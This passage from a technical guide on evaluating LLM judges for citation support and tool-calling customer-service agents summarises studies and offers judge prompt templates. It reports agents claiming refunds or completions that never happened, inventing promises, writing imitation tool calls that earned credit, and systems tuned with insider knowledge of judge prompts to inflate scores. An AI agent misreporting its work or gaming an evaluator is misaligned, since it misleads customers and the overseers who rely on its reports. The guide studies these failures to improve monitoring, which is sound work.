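weighted recall = total support / number of sentences = (1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.50

Poor citations lower precision, and sentences without support lower recall. A team should look at both, because precision is easy to inflate. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), a contestant's paper, points out that removing a bad citation can raise precision. If the assistant dropped the citation from the second sentence, precision would rise to 1.0, but recall would fall to 0.33.

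A shop should count contradictions separately, as in claim-by-claim scoring. The second sentence gets half credit because it is right about the postage, even though its promise about the refund is false.

### GPT-4o and the NIST assessors in 2024

The TREC 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation provided a large test of whether an LLM judge can label citation support as people do. The questions came from Bing's search logs, and the systems answered them from a collection of 113 million web passages. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's labels with those of NIST assessors for 45 submissions on 36 questions. To save money, the study had both check only the first passage that each sentence cited.

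On 22 questions, the assessors labelled the sentences from scratch. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it. The kappas in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-passage pairs | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label as GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| "No support" labels from people | 35% | 31% |
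| "No support" labels from GPT-4o | 18% | 19% |

Agreement of 56% is unimpressive, since chance would produce about 34%. GPT-4o gave the higher ratings of the two, and many of the disagreements involved partial support.

Thakur and colleagues had another person label 537 of the disputed pairs from scratch to find out who was right. For the questions that the assessors had also labelled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the pairs and with the NIST assessor on 31%. Some assessors had missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as failing to distinguish police from security specialists or ignoring the end of a sentence.

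This is one person's opinion, and a fairly lenient one, since they labelled half of the disputed pairs as fully supported. It still shows that when a judge disagrees with a human label, the judge isn't always wrong.

### Better labels or anchored assessors?

Agreement rose to 72% when the assessors could see GPT-4o's labels. One explanation is that the assessors' own labels improved. A tired assessor who sees an unexpected label may reread the passage and find the line they missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling in several languages, a model caught such an omission when it correctly labelled "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which annotators looking for clues about speakers had overlooked.

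The other explanation is *anchoring*, in which people shift their judgment towards an answer they have already seen. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) call this the "rubber-stamp effect" and cite experiments in which assessors followed a model's answer even when it was wrong. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring among crowdworkers who saw a model's suggestions, but left open whether experts resist it better.

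The TREC data can't separate the two explanations. The questions also differed between the two conditions, so the second set may have been easier to agree on, although GPT-4o's share of "no support" labels was almost the same in both. The extra round of labelling doesn't help much, because it covered only disputed pairs. If an assessor accepted a wrong label from GPT-4o, that pair counted as an agreement, so nobody checked it again.

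One result weakens the case for better labels. When assessors saw GPT-4o's label and overruled it, the independent person sided with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the assessor 37% of the time, so many of those corrections may not have been improvements.

Whichever explanation is right, the 72% is not a fair measure of GPT-4o's accuracy, because GPT-4o influenced the labels used to grade it. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* avoided this problem by seeing the model's label only after recording their own. If a team can't do that, it can plant some wrong labels among the judge's suggestions, as Dietz and colleagues propose, and count how many its assessors catch.

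### Similar rankings, different scores on single questions

In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) tested automatic nugget evaluation on the same 45 submissions, this time with 56 questions. For 36 questions, the assessors edited a nugget list that GPT-4o had drafted, and for the other 20 they wrote the list themselves. In both cases they then labelled the answers without seeing any model's labels. The researchers compared the scores from these labels with those from a fully automatic process, in which models chose the relevant documents, wrote the nuggets and labelled the answers.

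The two sets of scores ranked whole submissions similarly. On the questions with edited lists, Kendall's tau was 0.887 for the strict vital score, so about 94% of pairs of submissions were in the same order, if we ignore ties. Within a single question, the average tau was only 0.490, or about 75% of pairs. Errors on individual questions partly cancel out over a whole test, but not when a developer is investigating one bad answer.

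One question in the 2024 track asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, the trade in slaves and goods between Europe, Africa and the Americas. Under the automatic process, one answer fully covered four of nine vital nuggets, for a score of 0.44. With an edited list and human labels, the same answer covered one of six, for a score of 0.17. The difference came partly from the lists and partly from the labels. For example, both lists included the nugget that rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts. The answer mentioned transport to the coast but no forts, which GPT-4o labelled as full coverage and the assessor labelled as no coverage.

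Agreement improved when people edited the nugget list and GPT-4o only labelled the answers. The average tau within a question rose from 0.490 to 0.662, which means about 83% of pairs were in the same order. Editing a list took about an hour per question and writing one took about two and a half hours, but this is a sensible use of people's time because a finished list works for any number of answers.

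Pradeep and colleagues suggest that anchoring may also have affected the edited lists, which GPT-4o drafted. The fully automatic ranking of submissions agreed more closely with the ranking from edited lists (tau of 0.826) than with the ranking from lists that people wrote themselves (tau of 0.727), on the same number of questions. An hour of editing per question suggests that the assessors were careful, but even a careful editor may not think of a fact that the draft left out.

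GPT-4o was stricter than the human assessors about nuggets but more lenient about citations. In both tasks, it used the middle label more often than they did. On the edited lists, it labelled 19% of nuggets as partly covered, compared with 7% for the assessors. When citations were labelled from scratch, it marked 36% as partial support, compared with 25% for the assessors. Partial coverage earns nothing in the strict vital score, while partial support earns half a point, so using the middle label more often lowers the nugget score and can raise the citation score.

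### Longer questions and newer judges in 2025

The 2025 track used 105 longer questions. One covered athletes' pay, inclusion, the business of sport and the effects of new equipment. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, report human nugget scores for 22 of the questions and human support scores for 17. GPT-4.1 judged nugget coverage, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged citations.

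A team should measure both completeness and support, because a submission can score well on one and poorly on the other. In these results, the submission with the best human support score (0.84) had the lowest strict vital score (0.06), so a team that looked only at citations would have picked the least complete submission. The most complete submission, with a strict vital score of 0.39, had a weighted citation recall of only 0.36.

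GPT-4.1 and the assessors ranked submissions similarly when they used the same edited nuggets. Among the 20 submissions with human nugget labels, 171 of the 190 pairs were in the same order under both sets of published scores, 14 were in the opposite order, and the other 5 involved ties. But GPT-4.1 gave every submission a higher score than the assessors did, with an average of 0.34 compared with their 0.25. The year before, GPT-4o had been stricter than the assessors. A team that corrects its scores for a judge's strictness should therefore remeasure it whenever the team changes the model or the questions.

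GPT-OSS 120B also scored every submission higher than human assessors did, but by different amounts. Weighted recall rose from 0.48 with human assessors to 0.79 with the model for one submission, and from 0.54 to 0.60 for another, which reversed their order. Upadhyay and colleagues call the model a reliable substitute for human assessors at the level of whole submissions. Using it that way is reasonable for broadly ranking dozens of systems, but risky for choosing between two similar ones.

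Agreement on single items was much weaker. In a separate task, models rated the relevance of individual documents from 0 to 4. GPT-OSS 120B did best, matching the human rating for 34% of documents, with a kappa of 0.21. Yet a group of models that included GPT-OSS 120B ranked search systems much as people did.

### Judges and systems that share a method

A judge that agrees closely with people on current systems may not do so on later ones, because developers can build the judge's methods into them. This is the *circularity* objection. If a system chooses documents or sentences in the same way as the judge grades them, a high score may reflect only their shared method. Circularity is broader than self-preference because it can arise even when the judge has no bias towards its own model's writing.

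Dietz and colleagues simulated the problem with search results from TREC 2024. They used UMBRELA, which uses an LLM to grade how relevant a document is to a question. Among the 60 best search systems, UMBRELA and human assessors ranked roughly 8% of system pairs differently. When the researchers re-sorted each system's results by UMBRELA's grades and scored them with UMBRELA again, disagreement rose to 18%. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 according to UMBRELA, but only 0.68 to 0.72 according to human assessors.

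The re-sorting improved the results by human standards, so developers have a good reason to do it, but it also makes the judge much worse at telling the best systems apart. The simulation is an extreme case because the system and the judge used exactly the same grades, and it tested search results rather than written answers. A milder version of the problem could easily arise by accident if a chatbot and its judge used the same model with similar prompts.

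In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) proposes that people decide what matters and the model only looks for it. An expert reads answers from several systems, in random order and without the systems' names, and highlights or notes the important information. An LLM then turns each note into a clearly worded nugget, which the expert can edit. The expert can also preview which answers the judge would match to it. Committing to a view before seeing any suggestion reduces the risk of anchoring. The list can also include nuggets that answers should avoid, such as a promise of money within five working days. Ordinary nugget scores ignore these.

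The proposal is a prototype, and Dietz reports no test of whether it produces better lists. An expert who starts from the systems' answers may also miss a fact that all of them left out, so reading the source documents as well would be wise. Human-written lists are also vulnerable to circularity. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Insider Knowledge* that a system could get near-perfect automatic scores when its developers knew the judge's prompts and the human-written nuggets. A team should therefore keep part of its test set away from the people who tune the system, and have humans grade some of the answers directly.

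### A nugget list for the shop

For live conversations, the shop can write one list for each common type of question. At two and a half hours per list, twenty types of question would take 50 hours. For the original kettle conversation, the prompt might look like this:

```
QUESTION TYPE: Whether and when a refund will arrive
NUGGETS (written by staff):
1. VITAL: A refund takes up to ten working days.
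2. VITAL: A customer whose card is closed must give other bank
   details.
3. USEFUL: The shop sends an email when it issues a refund.
4. AVOID: The money will arrive within five working days.
TASK: For each nugget, quote the words in the reply that express
it, or write NONE. Then label the match FULL, PARTIAL or NONE.
Do not decide whether the nugget is true or important.
```

A program then calculates the score and fails any reply that matches an AVOID nugget. The second nugget applies only to some customers, so the program should skip it unless the conversation mentions a closed card. The kettle reply covers neither vital nugget and matches the AVOID nugget. A list written in advance can't show whether the money will arrive, because that depends on the payment system.

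## Tool-calling agents: what a judge misses when it reads only the reply

Each command that an agent sends to other software is a *tool call*. It names a tool and gives the values, or *arguments*, to use. The software returns a result, which the agent reads before it decides what to do next. The full record of messages, tool calls, results and final reply is called the *trajectory*. For the kettle, it might look like this:

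| Step | What the agent sent | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_order(order="K1042")` | Kettle, 60 euros, paid by card |
| 2 | `get_policy(item="kettle")` | Full refund for faulty goods, up to ten working days |
| 3 | `check_eligibility(order="K1042")` | Eligible for 60 euros |
| 4 | `issue_refund(order="K1042", amount=60)` | Error: card closed |
| 5 | Reply: the 60 euros are on their way to the original card | |

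A judge that reads only the reply can't know about the error in step 4.

Tools introduce at least six kinds of failure:

| Failure | What it would look like at the shop | Does it show in the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Often not |
| Invented argument | It requests the policy for a product code that appears nowhere in the conversation | Often not |
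| Skipped check | It sends the refund without checking eligibility | Often not |
| Ignored result | The check allows 50 euros, and the agent refunds 60 | Only if the reply gives the amount |
| Early stop | It promises to look into the matter and does nothing more | Yes |
| False claim of completion | It reports a refund that the payment system rejected | Only as a confident, normal-looking sentence |

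An agent that doesn't check who owns an order may do no harm in one conversation, but it can cost the shop money in another where the order belongs to somebody else. The shop therefore has reason to look for skipped checks even in conversations that ended well.

### High recall with no detection

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested how many of these failures a judge catches. The test used an invented support desk with seven tools and a written procedure that required the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and confirm eligibility before moving any money. A scripted agent always followed this procedure. Mohammadi then made one change to a correct run, such as deleting the eligibility check, and replayed the altered run so that every tool result was genuine. The test set had 400 runs, with 100 clean runs and 50 for each of six faults. The faults match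 the table above, except that the sixth was an invented promise added to the reply of an otherwise correct run.

One judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, saw only the request and the final reply. On the four faults that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs. These recall figures can't reflect any detection, because the text the judge read was identical to that of the clean run.

To expose this, Mohammadi compared each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

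paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A judge scores +1 if it flags every faulty run and no clean original, and 0 if it flags both equally often, however high its recall. The table compares the reply-only judge with the same model when it was shown every step and told to check each one against the procedure.

| Planted fault | Reply only: recall | Reply only: paired | Every step: recall | Every step: paired |
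|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Invented argument | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Skipped check | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Ignored result | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Early stop | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Invented promise | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

The reply-only judge flagged runs according to the kind of request. It flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, even though it had been told in the prompt that not seeing the steps was no evidence of a failure. It flagged none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent correctly passed an ineligible request to a human because the return was too late, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Skipped checks and ignored results can occur only where a refund is due, so the judge flagged more of those failures.

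Subtracting the overall false-alarm rate from recall doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 61% of faulty runs and 33% of clean ones, a difference of 28 points. Its paired discrimination over all faults was only 16 points, because many of the faults were in the kinds of request it tended to flag anyway. (Mohammadi calculated the paired figures from 251 of the 300 faults, since the judges had not seen the clean originals of the other 49.)

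Mohammadi reran the same model and prompt in October on a newer version of the model-serving software. Recall on the four hidden faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, but paired discrimination stayed at zero. A team that tracked only recall would have thought its judge had got much worse, when it had never detected these faults.

Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest judge in the test, flagged 397 of the 400 runs even when given every step. That gave it the highest recall in the study, 99%, but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

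### Showing the steps and asking about them

The step-checking judge had more material and a different instruction, so either could explain its success. In October, Mohammadi separated the two effects by giving the judge every step but asking only whether the reply gave any reason to report a fault. Paired discrimination on the four hidden faults was +0.69, compared with +1.00 when the judge was told to check each step. The judge still caught every skipped check and every wrong amount, but only 32 of 50 invented arguments and 6 of 50 wrong tools. Telling the judge to check each step without showing it the steps achieved nothing on these faults.

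So a judge needs the steps, and for the less conspicuous failures it also needs an instruction to go through them.

Even when the judge checked the steps, it often missed invented claims in the reply. Mohammadi had added one of four invented sentences to each reply in the last group. The judge caught the one about a 10-euro voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, the reply ended by telling the customer that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, though no tool result mentioned one. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure correctly, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

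The instructions did cover this case. The procedure required the agent to assert only what the results supported, and the judge's list of faults included unsupported claims. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented content in its explanation and accepted it. Taking a majority vote over three runs of the judge tripled the cost and didn't help, because in 32 of the 42 cases the vote missed, none of the three runs had flagged the sentence.

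The obvious remedy is a second judge call that only compares the reply with the tool results, much like the claim-by-claim faithfulness check for retrieved documents. Mohammadi did not test this.

### What the planted faults can't show

A judge that sees only the request and the reply can't detect a fault that leaves both unchanged. This is the only one of these results that applies to every judge. The others come from two small models, old by late 2026, tested on one invented support desk. A stronger judge might well notice the cancelled subscription. The 18% is based on only four invented sentences, so it is weak evidence about promises in general.

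The faults were also tidier than real ones. Each run had exactly one, and in 75 runs where the agent refunded too much, the reply still gave the correct amount, which gave the step-checking judge an extra clue. When Mohammadi had Qwen 2.5 14B handle 60 requests itself, a rule-based checker found 13 failures, all of them early stops. The step-checking judge caught only 6 of these, though it had caught nearly all the planted ones. The other seven agents had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that sounded like a solution. The reply-only judge caught 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, compared with 4 for the step-checking judge. (The checker can't detect wrong tools or unsupported claims, so some of those flags may have been right.)

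### Why most alarms can be false

Three quarters of Mohammadi's runs were faulty, which would be far too many in a real shop. Suppose instead that 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty, or 5%. The reply-only judge has a recall of 61% and a false-alarm rate of 33%, so it would flag about 31 of the faulty runs and about 314 of the 950 good ones.

precision = correct flags / all flags = 31 / (31 + 314) = 0.09

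Someone who reviewed all 345 flagged runs would find a fault in 9% of them. Picking runs at random would give 5%.

The step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 good runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, the upper end of the 95% interval. At that rate, with its recall of 86%, the judge would flag 43 faulty runs and 34 good ones, for a precision of about 55%. When failures are rare, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, so a team needs many good runs in its test set to estimate that rate well.

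How much a false alarm matters depends on what follows it. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, argue that a false pass is worse than a false fail because it lets a broken agent ship, while a false fail only leads to a retry. They fitted a rubric to labelled runs, which lowered a small judge's false-pass rate from 17.3% to 11.5%. The difference was three runs, so it is only a hint that such fitting helps. Their argument makes sense for testing before release. In live monitoring, where a person has to read every flagged conversation, 314 false alarms can lead that person to stop checking the flags.

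### When the agent claims a success that didn't happen

In the kettle example, the agent reported a refund that had failed. A run like this, in which the agent says it completed a task that failed, is called a *false success*. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (June 2026), Advani measured how often false successes occur and whether judges catch them. The first dataset contained 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a customer-service test and the successor to *τ-bench*. The runs came from eight families of models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and a program had already determined whether each one ended in the right state.

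Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) ended with a claim of success. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer can also operate the system and so may notice that nothing has changed. Across models, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so training a model to reason before it answers doesn't guarantee that it will report its failures accurately.

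Advani identified the claims by searching the last message for phrases such as "has been processed". A person who checked 200 of the clearer cases agreed with the program's labels on 91.5% of them (kappa 0.86).

Five judges then read a sample of about 300 runs: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each had to decide whether the agent had completed the task and give its confidence. Advani tried five prompts:

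- The whole run with a plain question
- The run without the agent's last message
- The whole run with a five-point checklist
- Only the customer's requests, tool calls and results
- The whole run with an instruction to go through it turn by turn

In a sixth condition, three of the judges also received the task specification, including the list of actions the agent should have taken.

The measure was *AUROC*, the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 0.64, without the agent's last message. It scored 0.58 with the last message and 0.63 with the task specification. GPT-4o never scored above 0.55.

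The judges seem to have relied on the agents' own accounts of whether they had succeeded. They rated failed runs as more suspicious when the agent reported the failure than when it claimed success. That would also explain why Sonnet did better without the last message, although a difference of 0.06 on so few runs could be chance.

Simple text classifiers, which count words and pairs of words, scored about 0.83 on tasks they hadn't been trained on. Advani concludes that they should be the first line of monitoring, and reports that when each flagged 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. That comparison is unfair to the judge, because the published precision and recall figures imply that about 7% of runs in the classifier's test set were false successes, compared with nearly half in the judge's. At that rate, even a perfect judge could catch only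 a little over a fifth of false successes by flagging 10% of runs.

The 0.83 is also somewhat inflated, because telecom runs made up 44% of the real successes but only 15 of the 616 false ones. A program that trusted every telecom run and checked nothing else would reach an AUROC of about 0.71 on the full set. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, averaged 0.70 at best.

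Advani's second data source was AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps for shopping, payments and music. The agent records "success" or "fail" in a database, so no one has to interpret its wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a record, agents had marked 76% as "success". The best judge scored 0.54 at telling these from the failures marked "fail", and a classifier scored 0.95. But the judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was "no" for every run. A perfect judge would have rated both groups alike and scored about 0.5, so the AppWorld result doesn't show that judges miss false successes.

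The tau2-bench result does show this for judges from 2024 and 2025, but judges don't always miss such errors. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a judge noticed that an agent's welcome email mentioned an attached employee handbook, but the tool call that sent it had no attachment. That mismatch was easier to see than most because the claim and the evidence against it were in the same call.

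### Credit for work the agent never did

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked their *OmniStepBench* scores for the same problem. They ran 42 models on 233 tasks, such as searching the web or editing files. An LLM judge, Qwen3.5-VL-Plus, scored all or part of 4,096 runs. The researchers then used fixed rules to pick out 182 runs with a positive score but little sign of work, and a second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed them with the complete record. It found no support for the score in 143 of these runs, and the researchers reset those scores to zero.

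| Cause | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Endless loop | 86 | The agent repeated itself until it ran out of space, and the judge still gave credit |
| Answer taken from the rubric | 26 | The judge mistook the reference answer in its own prompt for the agent's answer |
| Imitation tool call | 20 | The agent wrote text that looked like a tool call, but no tool ran |
| Broken output | 7 | The judge gave credit for an incomplete or garbled answer |
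| Timeout | 4 | The agent ran out of time, and the judge gave credit for unfinished work |

In one of the runs with an imitation tool call, the agent was supposed to write its answer to a file. It put a correct answer in a line of text that resembled a write command, but no file was created. The judge gave it full marks. In another run, the agent reported that a table contained no anomalies. The judge had read about two anomalies in the rubric and praised the agent for finding both.

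The 143 cases are only 3.5% of the judged runs, and 124 of them came from the twelve small models the researchers ran on their own hardware. The true number is probably higher, since the second judge saw only runs flagged by the rules. The audit also did not cover the opposite error, good work that received no credit. On 100 runs that human experts scored independently, the audit halved the average difference from the experts' scores, from 0.098 to 0.049 on a 0-to-1 scale.

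Part of the cause may be that the first judge's prompt contained a summary of the run, while the second judge had the full record. From a summary in which the agent writes the answer to a file, a judge can't tell whether the file exists.

### Judging each step before the next one

The judges discussed so far read finished runs. A judge can also check each step as it happens, which might stop a wrong refund before the agent issues it. But it then has to judge each step without seeing what the agent does next.

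Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, tested this on retail tasks from *τ-bench* and on data-analysis tasks. At each step, the judge received the agent's tools, everything that had happened so far and the agent's latest output. The judge had to explain each error it flagged. Three data scientists then read the complete runs and assessed 1,131 of these explanations.

| Judge | Flags | Right step and right explanation | Right step, poor explanation | Should not have flagged |
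|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |

More reasoning made GPT-OSS much more reliable. Qwen3 raised slightly fewer false alarms than GPT-OSS at high effort, but it also found far fewer errors, with 216 flags at the right step compared with 362. The number of errors that all three missed is unknown because the reviewers assessed only the flags.

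Even the better judges gave a poor explanation for more than a quarter of their flags. That does little harm if a person only wants to know where to look. But if the shop feeds the explanation back to the agent to help it correct itself, a wrong explanation could lead to a new mistake.

Some false alarms occur because the judge has not seen the later steps of the run. An agent that has looked up an order but not yet read the policy may be about to read it. The *Counsel* prompt partly addresses this by telling the judge to assume that the agent will do what it has announced, unless the run ends there. In the kettle example, a judge at step 4 would see a good refund command, because the error arrives only afterwards. It could first catch the failure at step 5, when the agent writes the reply.

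### Does the judge receive the tool calls at all?

A judge with the right instructions can still miss what it needs to evaluate if the software that builds its prompt leaves something out. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (November 2026), Xia, Lu and colleagues report that their program copied the text of each message but not the tool calls, which agents store in a separate field. As a result, 53 of the 60 steps they wanted judged appeared blank. The files still passed their integrity checks, which only detect whether a file has changed.

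The steps came from 30 runs in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a collection where people labelled each step as right or wrong. Each run supplied one wrong step and an earlier correct one. Five judges assessed the steps without the tool calls and again with them. They could answer "cannot decide", and a step counted as flagged only if the judge called it wrong twice.

| Judge | Wrong steps flagged (of 30): calls missing → restored | Correct steps flagged (of 30): calls missing → restored |
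|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 → 20 | 0 → 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 → 21 | 7 → 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 → 19 | 15 → 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 → 20 | 23 → 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 21 → 19 | 17 → 7 |

Only Claude Opus 5 consistently declined to judge the blank steps. The last three judges flagged slightly more wrong steps when they couldn't see them than when they could, so recall alone would make the prompt look effective. Checking how often judges flag correct steps exposes the problem, as the clean originals did in Mohammadi's test. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged as many correct steps as wrong ones until it received the calls.

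These are 2026 models, so using a strong judge does not prevent errors caused by missing input. Before using a judge, a team should run one conversation in which the agent acts without writing any text, and check that the action appears in the prompt the judge receives.

### What tool calls add to the base prompt

The new lines replace the base prompt's task, scale and output format, and add material and criteria.

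```
TASK: Decide whether the assistant followed the procedure and
whether its reply is true to what happened.
ADDED MATERIAL:
- The tools the assistant could use, with definitions: {tools}
- Every tool call with its arguments and its complete, unedited
  result, numbered in order: {steps}
- The procedure the assistant had to follow: {procedure}
PART 1, THE STEPS. Go through them in order. For each one, check:
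- Was this the right tool for the purpose?
- Does every argument come from the customer or an earlier result?
- Had the assistant already made every check required first?
- Did it act on what earlier results showed?
Then name any required step that is missing.
PART 2, THE REPLY. List every claim about what the assistant or
the shop has done or will do. For each, quote the result that
supports it and give its number, or write NONE. The assistant's
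own words are not evidence. Text that looks like a tool call but
has no result is not an action.
SCALE: FAIL if a step breaks the procedure, a required step is
missing, or a claim has NONE. UNKNOWN if a call or result is
missing from the record. Otherwise PASS.
OUTPUT: The number of the first wrong step, or NONE. The list of
claims. Then the verdict on its own line.
```

The judge needs the tool definitions to recognize a wrong tool, and the procedure to know which checks the shop requires. It also needs the unedited tool results, because a summary such as "the assistant issued a refund" would hide the error. Part 2 is included because Mohammadi's judge followed the steps closely and then accepted almost anything in the reply. Part 2 may work better as a separate call, which a team can test by adding invented promises to some of its good conversations and running both versions.

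In the kettle example, the judge should look for a result that supports the claim that the money is on its way, and find an error message instead. If the payment system had accepted the command but then failed to carry it out, the trajectory would contain no error, and the judge would have to pass an equally false reply.

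## Tool-calling agents: reference calls, state checks and judges that investigate

A program that reads the shop's payment records can catch a refund that the payment system accepted but never carried out. But programs can miss failures too, depending on what they check.

### Checking calls, records and events

*Reference matching* compares the agent's tool calls with calls that someone wrote in advance. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* does this by turning each call into a syntax tree, which separates the tool's name from its arguments, so differences in spacing don't matter. The *bfcl v3* documentation for EvalScope, a separate evaluation tool, describes checks on the names, types and structure of the arguments. Some BFCL tests also run the call to see whether it works.

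Matching an agent's calls against reference calls takes little compute and doesn't need a working copy of the shop's systems, but it doesn't check whether the calls had the intended effect. The refund call in the kettle conversation would match any sensible reference, even though the customer hasn't received the refund.

A *state check* examines the effect of the agent's tool calls. *τ-bench* compares the final database with the required one and checks that the agent's messages contain certain strings. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The run passes if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle and the messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can otherwise look up anything and word its replies freely.

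This freedom depends on careful task preparation. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, then looked for ambiguous instructions in the tasks it rarely or never completed. The string check is also crude. It would accept "I can't refund the 54.04" because the reply contains the right number.

In *ToolSandbox*, Lu and colleagues call an event that must happen during the run a *milestone* and one that must not happen a *minefield*. Some milestones can happen in any order. In one example, the agent must search the contacts and complete another step before it sends the message, but it can do either first. For a refund, the shop could require the agent to look up both the order and the policy before it moves any money, without specifying which to look up first.

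### How a state check passes a bad run

Some airline tasks in *τ-bench* ask for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right outcome for these tasks is an unchanged database, which an agent can also produce by doing nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent returning only empty responses passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%), while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

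If a test case calls for a refusal, the check should therefore require evidence that the agent did some work, for example that it looked up the order and told the customer why it couldn't help. In their checklist for state checks, Zhu and colleagues add that the required outcome should include every end state a successful run could produce. They also recommend checking records unrelated to the task, because a run that refunds the right customer should still fail if the agent also cancelled somebody else's order.

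A run can also reach the right end state while breaking the rules. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) used GPT-5 as a judge, giving it the policy, the correct outcome and the full record of each *τ-bench* run. The judge looked for six kinds of violation: breaking a policy, misstating a policy, misreporting data, claiming an action that didn't happen, ignoring the customer's wishes and leaving a question unanswered. The table shows how many runs passed the benchmark's own check, and how many still passed if any violation counted as a failure.

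| Agent | Retail: original → no violations | Airline: original → no violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 60% → 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% → 27% | 48% → 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% → 16% | 40% → 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the passing runs had at least one violation. Mistral beat Kimi in retail under the original check and lost to it under the stricter one, so a team that relied on the state check could have picked the wrong agent. (These runs are the opposite of the false successes that Advani studied.)

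Cao and colleagues count a misquoted rule as heavily as an unauthorized refund, so the 78% doesn't mean that 78% of the passing runs did harm. In the airline runs, broken policies accounted for only 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the agent, and most of the others concerned what the agent told the customer. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future work.

The researchers read all 131 passing airline runs that the judge, GPT-5, had flagged, and they confirmed about 95% of them. They don't report a similar review of the passing runs it hadn't flagged, so the true shares could be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, so its lead warrants some caution.

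State checks can also fail good runs. Cao and colleagues found tasks whose required outcome left out a legitimate alternative, so the database comparison penalized an agent for a change that another part of the same benchmark accepted.

Programs can check much of an agent's procedure, so a team doesn't need a judge for every violation. *MANTRA* (2026) generates checks on the whole run, including for airline and retail tasks. One measure is how often an agent changes a record too early. Six models attempted 285 tasks five times each, and none followed the procedures very closely.

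Such rules need to allow some variation, though. When Mohammadi added a rule that required tools to be called in a fixed order, it flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the other rules had passed. ToolSandbox's approach is safer because it fixes the order only where order matters.

### AgentJudgeBench: four scores for one plan

Lu and colleagues replaced the judge with programs but did not measure how often a judge scores tool calls incorrectly. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (August 2026) measured how closely judges reproduce a program's scores. They generated 3,808 tasks from 15 business fields, each task with 8 to 19 available tools and a reference sequence of two to five calls. Each request had easy, medium and hard versions, with increasingly vague wording but the same reference sequence. Five models, from SmolLM3 3B to GPT-5.4, wrote out the calls they would make. The models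 did not run any tools, so the test covers planned calls but not how models handle results.

The program gives each plan four scores. Suppose the reference for the kettle is `find_order`, `get_policy`, `check_eligibility` and `issue_refund`, and the agent leaves out the eligibility check.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | 1 − (missing tools + extra tools) / required tools = 1 − (1 + 0) / 4 | 0.75 |
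| Argument structure | Average over the agent's calls: 1 if the argument names match, 0.5 if there are extra ones, 0 if one is missing | 1 |
| Order | Positions with the right tool / required calls = 2 / 4 | 0.5 |
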